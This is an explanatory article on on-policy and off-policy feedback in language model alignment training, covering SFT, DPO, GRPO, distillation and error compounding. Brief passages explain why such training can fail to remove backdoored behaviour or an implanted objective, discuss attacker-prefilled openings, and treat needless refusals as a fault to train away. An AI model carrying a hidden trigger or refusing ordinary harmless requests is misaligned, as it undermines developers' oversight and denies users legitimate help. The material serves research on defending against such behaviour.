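# On-policy and off-policy feedback in AI alignment training

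## What on-policy and off-policy mean when training a language model

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, which gives it a general command of language. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, including how it follows instructions, how it works through problems, and which requests it refuses. Alignment training is the part of post-training that aims to make the model behave well. It runs text through the model and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute its predictions, so that some of that text becomes more probable and some less.

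On-policy training uses responses that the current version of the model has just written. Off-policy training uses responses from any other source, such as people, a different model or an older version of the same one. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Language model researchers often use them loosely.

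### A policy, a prefix and a rollout

Given the prompt "Which cleaning products should I never mix?", a language model assigns a probability to every possible first token rather than retrieving a single stored answer. It might give 60% to "Never", 25% to "Bleach", 5% to "I", and small amounts to everything else. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get probabilities for the next token.

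In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, spell out the translation. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, and the model is the policy, written $\pi$. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

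$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A rollout is one complete response sampled in this way during training. One rollout might read "Never mix bleach with ammonia, because together they give off toxic gas." Another, from the same model and the same prompt, might read "I can't help with that."

Each token changes the prefix and so changes what is likely to follow. After "I can't", a refusal is close to certain, however much the model has learned about bleach. If every answer in the training set opens with "Never mix", the model never sees how to continue well from "I can't". It then hasn't been trained to recover when it writes "I can't" in use, and this causes the compounding errors that people associate with off-policy data.

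### What each method takes in and what it changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes prompts with target responses and raises the probability of each target. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. A token that the model already expected contributes little, and a surprising one pulls hard. SFT has no way to mark a response as bad. It only pushes towards the text in the dataset, so whoever picked that text has already done the judging.

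Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a prompt with two responses, one chosen ($y_c$) and one rejected ($y_r$), together with a frozen reference copy of the model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

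Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy. Each fraction is a response's current probability divided by its probability when training began. The update widens the gap between the two fractions. The loss depends only on this gap, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster.

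Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes prompts and a source of rewards, and no responses at all, because the model writes those during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek that introduced the method, describes the steps. The model samples a group of responses to one prompt (64 in that paper), a reward model or a rule scores each, and the algorithm turns the score $r_i$ into an advantage:

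$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token in the response gets that same advantage. Suppose the model answers the cleaning question four times, giving three useful answers with a reward of 1 each and one needless refusal with a reward of 0. The useful answers each get an advantage of +0.58 and the refusal gets −1.73, so training makes the tokens in the useful answers more probable and those in the refusal less probable. If all four answers had been refusals, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with older algorithms because it relies on comparing answers within a group.

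Distillation trains a student model to imitate the next-token probabilities of a teacher, usually a larger or better-trained model. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the responses to the prompts. The student can then learn to match the teacher's full probabilities at each position, or it can be trained with plain SFT on the teacher's text, which takes less compute. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses, and the teacher scores each token by the probability it would have assigned to that token given the same prefix.

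*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example of such scoring. A small student model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan incorrectly because it treated the question as pure arithmetic and left out the melting. The tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning received the heaviest penalties. The final answer was also wrong but received no penalty, because it was predictable from the text before it. A single reward for the whole response could not have distinguished between these tokens.

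On-policy self-distillation uses the same model as both teacher and student, but gives the teacher extra context, such as a safety instruction. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes a version in which this context is a correct reference solution.

### Three questions behind the two labels

"On-policy" means that the model being trained wrote the response and has not changed since. The term does not specify who judged the response, though people often assume it does.

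*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability that GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, assigns to its own responses with the probability it assigns to responses written by Google's PaLM 2 S. The PaLM responses were clearly less probable, even compared with GPT-2 Large's own rejected responses. If GPT-2 Large were trained on the PaLM responses, much of the training would therefore be on prefixes that it would seldom reach itself.

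The second question, how far the model has moved, matters even when the model wrote the whole dataset. Guo and colleagues distinguish an initial shift, which exists when another model wrote the data, from a gradual shift, which grows as updates move the model away from its starting point. If a model generates its whole dataset before training, the data is on-policy only for the first update. Thinking Machines found that SFT on a model's own fresh samples made it worse at following instructions, though one might expect such training to change nothing. Their tentative explanation is that every finite batch differs slightly from the probabilities that produced it, so the first updates change the model a little, and the remaining samples then come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained.

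GRPO corrects for small gaps of this kind with a method from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). It weights each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling, and it clips that ratio to limit how much stale text can change the model. The correction has an effect only when the developer makes several updates on one batch. The *DeepSeekMath* run made a single update per batch, so it always trained on text from the current model.

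The judge may be a person, a reward model trained on human choices, a rule that checks an answer, another language model or the model itself. New text doesn't make any of these judges reliable. Guo and colleagues point out that a reward model usually learns from a fixed set of older responses and then has to score whatever the current model writes. In on-policy training, the model learns from its own text, and that text moves further from the responses the reward model was trained on.

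### Online and offline collection

Offline training uses a dataset that is complete before training starts, while online training keeps adding new responses from the model as it changes. In practice, these categories overlap heavily with off-policy and on-policy, but *BPO* (2024) treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning. In asynchronous training, the subject of *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning*, one process generates new samples while another trains on slightly earlier ones. The training is online because new data keeps arriving, but it is also slightly off-policy because each response comes from a slightly older model. Usage varies between papers, and Guo and colleagues reserve "online" for responses that the current model writes and a judge scores immediately.

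Much confusion comes from applying these words to algorithms. People call DPO an offline algorithm because its usual dataset is a fixed collection of pairs, but its loss takes two responses and a preference, and works the same way however old the pair is. Lanchantin and colleagues vary how often they refresh the copy of the model that writes the responses. Let $s$ be the number of updates between refreshes. With $s = \infty$ the copy never refreshes and DPO is offline. With $s = 1$ it refreshes after every update and DPO is fully online. They also ran values between 5 and 100, which they call semi-online. Iterative DPO, in which the model trains on a whole dataset, writes a new one and starts again, is closer to offline. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls such methods only partially online, because the data arrives in batches.

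*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) shows clearly that the data stream determines whether training is online or offline. Tang, Guo and colleagues trained a model online and saved every batch in order. Then they restarted from the same initial model and ran the "offline" algorithm on the saved file. The two runs matched, apart from small numerical noise in the hardware, because the starting point, loss and sequence of data were the same, which made each update the same. Shuffling the file breaks the match, because the model is then trained on text from late in the original run before it has reached the state that generated that text. A developer who keeps refreshing the samples is therefore doing online training, whatever the algorithm is called.

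### On-model and off-model data

Off-policy data can be divided by which model wrote it. It is on-model if it came from the model being trained, perhaps at an earlier point in training or under another prompt, and off-model if it came from a different model.

Data can be on-model but off-policy. For example, a developer tells a model to talk like a pirate, asks it a few thousand ordinary questions and saves the answers. The developer then trains the model to give those answers to the same questions without the pirate instruction. The model's own parameters produced every token, so the data is on-model. But the developer sampled from $\pi(y \mid c, x)$, where $c$ is the pirate instruction, $x$ is the question and $y$ is the answer, and then trained $\pi(y \mid x)$. The data is off-policy because these are different distributions, and without the instruction the model would almost never open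 an answer with "Arr".

A common recipe in alignment training uses the same method, with an instruction to be careful about dangerous requests in place of the pirate. The prompted model's answers keep many of its own habits, such as how it lays out a calculation or checks a step, whereas careful answers copied from another model bring in that model's habits along with its caution.

The classification changes again if the student answers the bare question in its ordinary voice and a copy with the pirate instruction in its context scores each token. In this setup, called on-policy self-distillation, the text is on-policy and the instruction affects the student only through the scores.

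The boundary of "on-model" is blurry for early checkpoints. A checkpoint from before any post-training may write very differently from the finished model, even though the finished model was trained from it. The term is therefore less informative for earlier checkpoints.

### Two directions of KL divergence

Distillation needs a measure of how far the student is from the teacher. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so there are two versions. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, write them as follows, for a teacher $\pi_T$ and a student $\pi_S$ at one prefix, summing over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

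$$\text{Forward KL} = \sum_v \pi_T(v) \log \frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)} \qquad \text{Reverse KL} = \sum_v \pi_S(v) \log \frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Forward KL averages over what the teacher would write, and reverse KL over what the student would write. Suppose that the teacher opens its answer to the cleaning question with "Never" 90% of the time and with "Bleach" 10% of the time, and that both openings lead to good answers. Compare two imperfect students, using natural logarithms:

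| Student | "Never" | "Bleach" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads evenly | 50% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Settles on one | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Forward KL is lower for the even student and reverse KL is lower for the settled one, because of the "Bleach" term. The teacher uses that opening one time in ten, and the settled student almost never does. In the forward formula, this adds $0.1 \times \log(0.1/0.0001) \approx 0.69$ to the settled student's score, and the term grows without limit as the student's probability goes to zero. The reverse formula multiplies the log ratio by the student's own tiny probability, so the term is close to zero. Forward KL is therefore called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", a mode being one of the peaks of a distribution. A student that copied the 90/10 split exactly would score zero on both. The direction matters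 when the student can't match the split, because it is too small or training stops early.

The choice of KL direction is separate from the choice of whether the student or the teacher writes the response. As Piskorz and colleagues put it, the writer determines which prefixes come up in training, and the direction determines how to compare the student and teacher at each prefix. Researchers usually pair forward KL with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's, partly for convenience. When the student samples a token, the token's log-probability under the student minus its log-probability under the teacher equals, on average, the reverse KL at that position. This method needs only one number from the teacher per token, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the most common implementation. Anyone with access to the teacher's full probabilities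 can use either direction with either model's text. Piskorz and colleagues did so, and in their experiments with small students, the KL direction had a clearer effect on accuracy than the source of the text.

Reverse KL is also used outside distillation. The GRPO loss defined in *DeepSeekMath* includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the current model to a frozen reference copy, which keeps the model from moving too far from that copy as it is trained to increase reward.

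### The methods side by side

Thinking Machines sort training methods by who writes the text and how dense the feedback is. A single reward per response carries roughly the same amount of information regardless of the response's length, while feedback on each token carries more as the response gets longer. The table below adds the source of the feedback. Its last column describes standard practice, but there are exceptions. For example, *DeepSeekMath* also reports on a version of GRPO with a reward for each reasoning step.

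| Method | Who writes the text | Who supplies the feedback | Feedback per token or per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human text | People | The people who wrote or selected the targets | Per token |
| Off-policy distillation | The teacher | The teacher, through its text or its probabilities | Per token |
| DPO on fixed pairs | Other models, people or an older checkpoint | People or an AI annotator, before training | Per response, by comparison within a pair |
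| Online DPO | The current model | A reward model, a rule or an AI annotator, during training | Per response, by comparison within a pair |
| GRPO | The current model, several times per prompt | A reward model or a rule | Per response, relative to the group average |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher | Per token |
| On-policy self-distillation | The student | The same model with extra context | Per token |

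## How each kind of data fails: compounding error and unsampled behaviour

A model trained on someone else's text will, in use, reach prefixes that the text never contained, while a model trained on its own text gets no direct feedback on responses it doesn't write. Researchers studying imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert, analysed the first problem well before modern language models. The second follows from the basic formula of reinforcement learning.

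### Copying an expert

Suppose a program learns to drive a simulated car by copying a human driver. Its training data pairs each state the human visited, mostly in the middle of the road, with the human's steering. Then the program drives by itself, makes a small error and drifts towards the verge. The human never drove there, so the program has no example of how to steer back, and it will probably err again.

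Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get, using a result from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $\epsilon$ the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. Then

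$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi$ is the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert. One factor of $T$ is there because the learner has $T$ opportunities to leave the expert's path, so the chance that it leaves at all is at most $T\epsilon$. The other is there because, once it has left, it may pay the full cost on every remaining step.

With $T = 200$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost can reach 40, although the same learner would average only 0.2 mistakes if someone kept putting it back on the expert's path. The extra cost reaches 40 only if all the error falls on the first step. If the error is spread evenly, the same argument gives about 20. Ross and colleagues also quote an exact formula for a sequence-prediction example, which gives 17.7 mistakes at these values. The formula applies to a learner that predicts each item from the one before, so one slip makes every later item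 wrong until a second slip happens to undo it.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a learner to imitate the expert's demonstrations. Then the learner acts, and the expert labels each state the learner visits with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to the dataset, retrains on all the data, and repeats. At the end it keeps the version that does best in validation.

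If a learner has error $\epsilon$ on the states that it visits itself, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

The recoverability factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$, the bound in the example is 0.2. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, as when a car goes over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings the bound back to 40.

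The contrast between 40 and 0.2 is a little unfair to plain imitation, because the two bounds measure $\epsilon$ on different states. A learner that errs once in a thousand steps in the middle of the road may err far more often near the edge, and DAgger has to teach it to drive in both places. DAgger's full guarantee also adds a constant, which could easily exceed 0.2. The guarantee requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$, unlimited samples in each round, and a loss that is strongly convex in the learner's parameters, which a neural network's loss is not. The expert must also know what to do in states it would never have entered.

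On-policy distillation applies this idea to text. Thinking Machines names DAgger as an inspiration and compares off-policy distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions that a novice will seldom reach. GRPO, like DAgger, trains on states that the learner visits, but its reward only scores what the learner did, without showing what it should have done instead.

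### How far the bound applies to text

In a driving task, loss accumulates for every second the car stays in a ditch, whereas developers usually grade a response once, as a whole. *Projected Distillation* (2026), which trains a model on corrected versions of answers, points out that with a single pass-or-fail outcome the loss can't exceed 1. If a student departs from its teacher with probability 0.001 at each of 200 tokens, the chance of at least one departure is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%. Even if every departure ruined the answer, the pass rate would fall by at most about 18 percentage points.

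*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) gives a worst case in which the distance between the student's and the teacher's distributions over whole reasoning traces grows quadratically with the number of steps. But the paper measures this distance as total variation, which can't exceed either 1 or the per-step distance times the number of steps. The quadratic rate therefore makes sense only for error added up over all the steps.

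Some wrong tokens also do much more harm than others. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, call a position a bridge if the next token must be exact and a garden if it can vary. In the answer about cleaning products, replacing "Never" with "Don't" changes nothing important. After "Never mix bleach with", writing "water" instead of "ammonia" leaves out the warning that matters. To measure the difference, they force one token at one prefix, let the teacher choose all the others, and record how much the student's imitation error rises on the resulting text.

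*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which about 9% of tokens in natural text counted as "key". Models' prediction error on those tokens correlated strongly with their task performance (about −0.96), while their error on the other 91% hardly correlated with it. This suggests that most token errors have little effect on task performance. But the few tokens that matter may be different in safety training, so the same errors aren't necessarily harmless there.

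A further reason for doubt about the quadratic bound concerns the loss. The bound takes $\epsilon$ as given and counts disagreements step by step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed the logarithmic loss that SFT actually uses. For an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, they proved that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{shortfall in expected reward} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

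Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ the largest total reward in one run, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner chooses among. The length $T$ doesn't appear. The proof counts whole runs that contain any disagreement. Learner and expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting, and switching from the expert's states to the learner's adds no error.

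The result requires that the learner can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, no online method does better in general. If the expert chooses at random, as a language model does, the shortfall shrinks more slowly as data is added, but with one score per response it still doesn't grow with the response's length.

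Their experiments mostly agree. The shortfall didn't grow with length for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but it did for a small text task, closing brackets in the right order. They attribute the growth to the task, since longer bracket sequences need a more complex network to represent the expert.

A small student of a large teacher violates the first condition. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can then grow with length. In its construction, the student could represent a model whose squared distance from the teacher is at most $\epsilon^2$, yet next-token training picks one whose squared distance is on the order of $\epsilon^2 T$, where $T$ is the sequence length. The same barrier applies to any training objective that sums a loss over tokens, including those of online imitation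 algorithms. Collecting the student's own text is therefore not guaranteed to fix the problem when the student is too weak to match the teacher.

Online learning can still help. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate and its second is easy. An offline learner has to master the first action, while an online learner can get it wrong and learn to correct the mistake at the second step. Much of the practical case for on-policy training of language models depends on this kind of recovery, more than on the quadratic bound.

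The evidence on how much error compounds in real text is mixed. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found only a limited loss of quality when models continued from their own text, and the loss did not grow with the length of the prefix. Those models were far weaker than today's and were not writing long chains of reasoning. Wang and colleagues worked with newer models and defined exposure bias as the student's imitation error on its own prefixes minus its error on the teacher's. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student on a mixture of the teacher's full probabilities and single sampled tokens. This student matched the teacher less well on the teacher's text than one trained on the full probabilities alone, but it scored higher on benchmarks because its exposure bias was lower. Exposure bias therefore does hurt performance, and developers can reduce it without sampling from the student.

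### The policy gradient and the response that nobody sampled

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the aim is to increase the expected reward for a prompt $x$:

$$V(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Only the probabilities depend on the parameters $\theta$, so the gradient, the direction in which $V$ rises fastest, is $\sum_y r(y) \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. By the chain rule, $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. Replacing $\nabla \pi$ with $\pi \nabla \log \pi$ gives

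$$\nabla_\theta V = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This step turns the sum into an average over the model's own responses, which a developer can estimate from $G$ samples:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} r(y_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

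Each $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction that makes one response more probable, and the reward sets how far to go. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi] = 0$. That is why GRPO can subtract the group mean. (The mean includes the response being scored, which only rescales the result.)

A response that the model didn't sample has no term in $\hat{g}$. However terrible or excellent it is, its reward never enters the calculation. Suppose that a behaviour has a probability of 0.001 on some prompt. The chance that it appears at least once in 8 samples is

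$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.8\%$$

If a behaviour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each sample, it takes about 693 samples to have an even chance of seeing it and about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. Using more prompts also helps. If the behaviour is equally likely on each of 10,000 prompts, it will appear about 80 times in 8 samples per prompt.

Training can still indirectly change the probability of responses that were not sampled. Raising the probability of some responses lowers that of others, and because all responses share the model's parameters, training on one also affects similar ones. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) shows that these side effects can be harmful. In its simplified model, the total probability of correct responses can rise while the probability of unsampled correct responses falls.

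The danger is greatest at intermediate group sizes. Suppose half of a model's responses are acceptable, and 1% of all its responses are of a rare acceptable kind, such as a frank answer that also gives the number of a poison helpline. Their formula puts the chance that a group produces an update but contains no response of the rare kind at 49% with 2 samples, 92% with 8, 72% with 32 and 8% with 256. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare kind.

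Plyusov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in training on mathematics. Increasing the number of samples per prompt from 2 to 8 improved accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts. When they kept 8 samples but gave less weight to prompts the model already answered well, that share rose from 64.1% to 70.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

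### Why identical rewards teach GRPO nothing

Sampling a behaviour isn't enough for GRPO to learn from it if the rest of the group earns the same reward. If every response in a group has reward $c$, the mean is $c$, so the numerator of each advantage is $c - c = 0$. The standard deviation is also zero, which would make the advantage 0/0, but implementations set it to zero by convention. The advantage multiplies every reward-driven term in the update, so the reward-driven gradient is zero. *ExTra* (2026) notes that only the KL penalty then remains, if the developer uses one.

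Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the size of the update for rewards of 0 and 1. If $k$ of $G$ responses earn a 1, the update is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average $\nabla \log \pi$ of the rewarded and unrewarded responses. The multiplier peaks at an even split and is zero when the group is unanimous. If each response earns a 1 with probability $p$, a group is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For $p = 0.001$ and $G = 8$, that is 99.2%.

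Unanimous groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick used the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 215,608 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each. They calculated that 44% of groups of 8 would be unanimous, and 17% of groups of 64. They call the 11.2% of problems that the model solved either always or never "irreducible", which slightly overstates the case. A model with a success rate of 0.001 on a problem would fail all 64 attempts 94% of the time, but it would eventually succeed given enough attempts.

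DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every response earns the same reward and samples replacements. This saves computation but can't produce a difference in reward where the model always behaves the same way. The same difficulty arises in attempts to train away backdoors. When a rare failure is sampled, GRPO penalizes it heavily. If seven responses earn a 1 and one earns a 0, the bad response gets an advantage of −2.65 and each good one gets +0.38.

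### Coverage

Coverage means whether the training data includes the responses that matter. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it for a target distribution $\pi$ and a model $\hat{\pi}$ as

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat{\pi}) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The value is the share of the target's responses to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of the target's probability, so lower is better despite the name. If the target is an ideal assistant that would give a certain answer half the time, and the model gives it one time in a thousand, the target's probability is 500 times the model's. That answer counts as missing at $N = 8$ and as covered at $N = 1{,}000$.

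Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the best. For GRPO and similar methods, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. A model's average prediction loss can be a poor guide to coverage. On a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, because an average can improve even when the model has almost stopped producing a few valuable responses.

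Zhao and colleagues distinguish between a model that seldom reaches a useful prefix and one that reaches it but gives the right next token too little probability. Demonstrations can supply a response that the model would never have written, but they leave out the prefixes that follow the model's own mistakes unless somebody deliberately writes them in. Fresh samples include those prefixes in proportion to how often they occur, but leave out good continuations that the model hardly ever tries. Many developers therefore start with SFT and switch to on-policy training once the desired behaviour appears at a reasonable rate.

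### Frequent mistakes and rare inputs

For a safety problem, the practical question is how often the model shows the fault on the training prompts. The table gives the chance that a group of 8 responses contains both good and bad ones, assuming the judge marks each one correctly.

| Fault | Share of responses with the fault | Groups of 8 with mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal of a harmless question | 30% | 94% |
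| Occasional harmful answer | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Backdoor, trigger absent from the prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor, trigger in the prompt, works most of the time | 90% | 57% |
| Backdoor, trigger in the prompt, works every time | 100% | 0% |

On-policy training works well for needless refusals because the model produces plenty of both refusals and helpful answers, and each update compares them. It can't fix a backdoor if the prompts don't include the trigger, however many responses the model gives to ordinary questions. A dataset of someone else's good answers to those questions has the same limitation. Even after the developer finds the trigger, if the backdoor works every time, GRPO has no good response to compare with the bad ones. Someone then has to supply a good response from outside or change the prompt until the model produces one.

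Compounding error is the more likely cause when the model starts a response badly and can't stop. If its safety data contains only refusals that begin at the first token, it has no examples of breaking off after "Sure, here are the steps". If the model opens that way in 5% of its responses, fresh samples will include the opening, and a reward can favour the responses that then break off, provided some do. If it opens that way only because an attacker has written the first few words, ordinary sampling won't produce the opening, so the developer has to put those words into the training data, even if the model writes the rest.

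## Preference optimization with fixed pairs and with fresh samples

DPO can train on any two responses to a prompt, so researchers can use the same loss function and change only the source of the pairs. In a large 2024 comparison, fresh pairs from the current model gave better results. Later studies found that whether fresh pairs work better depends on the task and on how good the model's own responses already are. DPO can also make the chosen response less probable, and using fresh pairs removes only one of the causes.

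### The DPO loss, term by term

DPO starts from an objective that developers previously pursued with reinforcement learning. It combines the expected reward with a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference copy of the model:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the older approach, a developer trains a reward model $r$ on human preferences, then samples from the language model and reinforces the responses with high reward. DPO needs no separate reward model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, set out the reasoning, which begins with a formula for the policy that maximizes this objective:

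$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, puts the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z$ terms cancel in the difference. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, gives each response an implied reward of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. The log ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered the response's probability.

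The margin $m$ is the chosen response's implied reward minus the rejected one's, so $\sigma(m)$ is the implied probability that the judge picks $y_c$. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, $-\log \sigma(m)$. Before training, both log ratios are 0, so $m = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

An update moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,(1 - \sigma(m))\,\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right]$$

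The first gradient acts to raise the probability of the chosen response, and the second to lower that of the rejected one. The factor in front shrinks slowly as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, it starts at 0.05 and falls to a tenth of that only when the difference between the two log ratios reaches about 29. DPO therefore keeps training the model to widen the margin long after it clearly favours the chosen response.

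### One round with each kind of pair

Suppose a developer uses fixed pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many different models. For the question about cleaning products, the dataset might pair a careful warning from a strong model with "Mix whatever you have, it all cleans" from a weak one. A judge has already marked the warning as better. Without generating any text, the software computes the log-probability of each response under the current model and the reference copy, uses them to calculate the margin, and updates the model. If the current model would never have written the bad answer, half of the update suppresses a response that was not a problem.

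With fresh pairs, the developer supplies only the prompt. The current model writes several responses, perhaps "Never mix bleach with ammonia" and "I can't help with that". A judge scores them, the best becomes $y_c$ and the worst becomes $y_r$, and the loss and update are the same as before. The updated model writes the responses for the next round, so if needless refusals have become rare by then, the new pairs show whatever faults remain. This requires extra computation and a judge throughout training, and the judge's errors affect every round. Neither fixed nor fresh pairs help with a behaviour that appears in neither response, which is one reason DPO can fail to remove an implanted objective.

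Many studies take a middle course by sampling pairs from the starting model once, labeling them and training on that fixed set. Papers often call such pairs "on-policy", although they are on-policy only for the first update.

### Five explanations for the online advantage

Tang and colleagues ran their 2024 comparison with T5X models, an older Google family. They used the IPO loss, which is related to DPO but moves the difference between the log ratios towards a fixed target instead of always widening it. In place of human judges, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel four public datasets and later to determine win rates. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter model on the relabelled pairs. The online runs trained the same model on its own samples, which were labelled by a small preference model trained on those pairs.

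The online runs therefore had no additional information about what the judge preferred, but they generally had higher win rates at a given KL divergence from the starting model, and their peak win rates were higher on all four datasets. The advantage was large for summarization and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and for comparisons between chatbots. With both methods, win rates eventually fell as the models moved further from the starting model.

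One possible explanation for online training's advantage was that its text is more varied. Training offline on the shuffled data from an online run tests this, because the data contains the same prompts, responses and labels. This did little better than training on the original pairs, except on the chatbot comparisons. Slight shuffling did no harm, so slightly stale samples are acceptable.

Training on better responses didn't close the gap between offline and online training either. When both responses in each pair came from the final online model, which had a high win rate, offline training improved only slightly on the starting model. In theory, it should have produced a model better than the one that wrote the responses. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails because it assumes every possible response has some chance of appearing in the dataset.

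A model trained this way also works as a classifier, because one can check which of two responses has gained more probability since training began. Offline training raised accuracy on the fixed pairs to between 60% and 70%, while the online models stayed below 50%. But the online models wrote better responses, and among the offline models, accuracy had little relation to win rate. Offline training can therefore improve how well a model ranks text from other sources without much improving its own writing.

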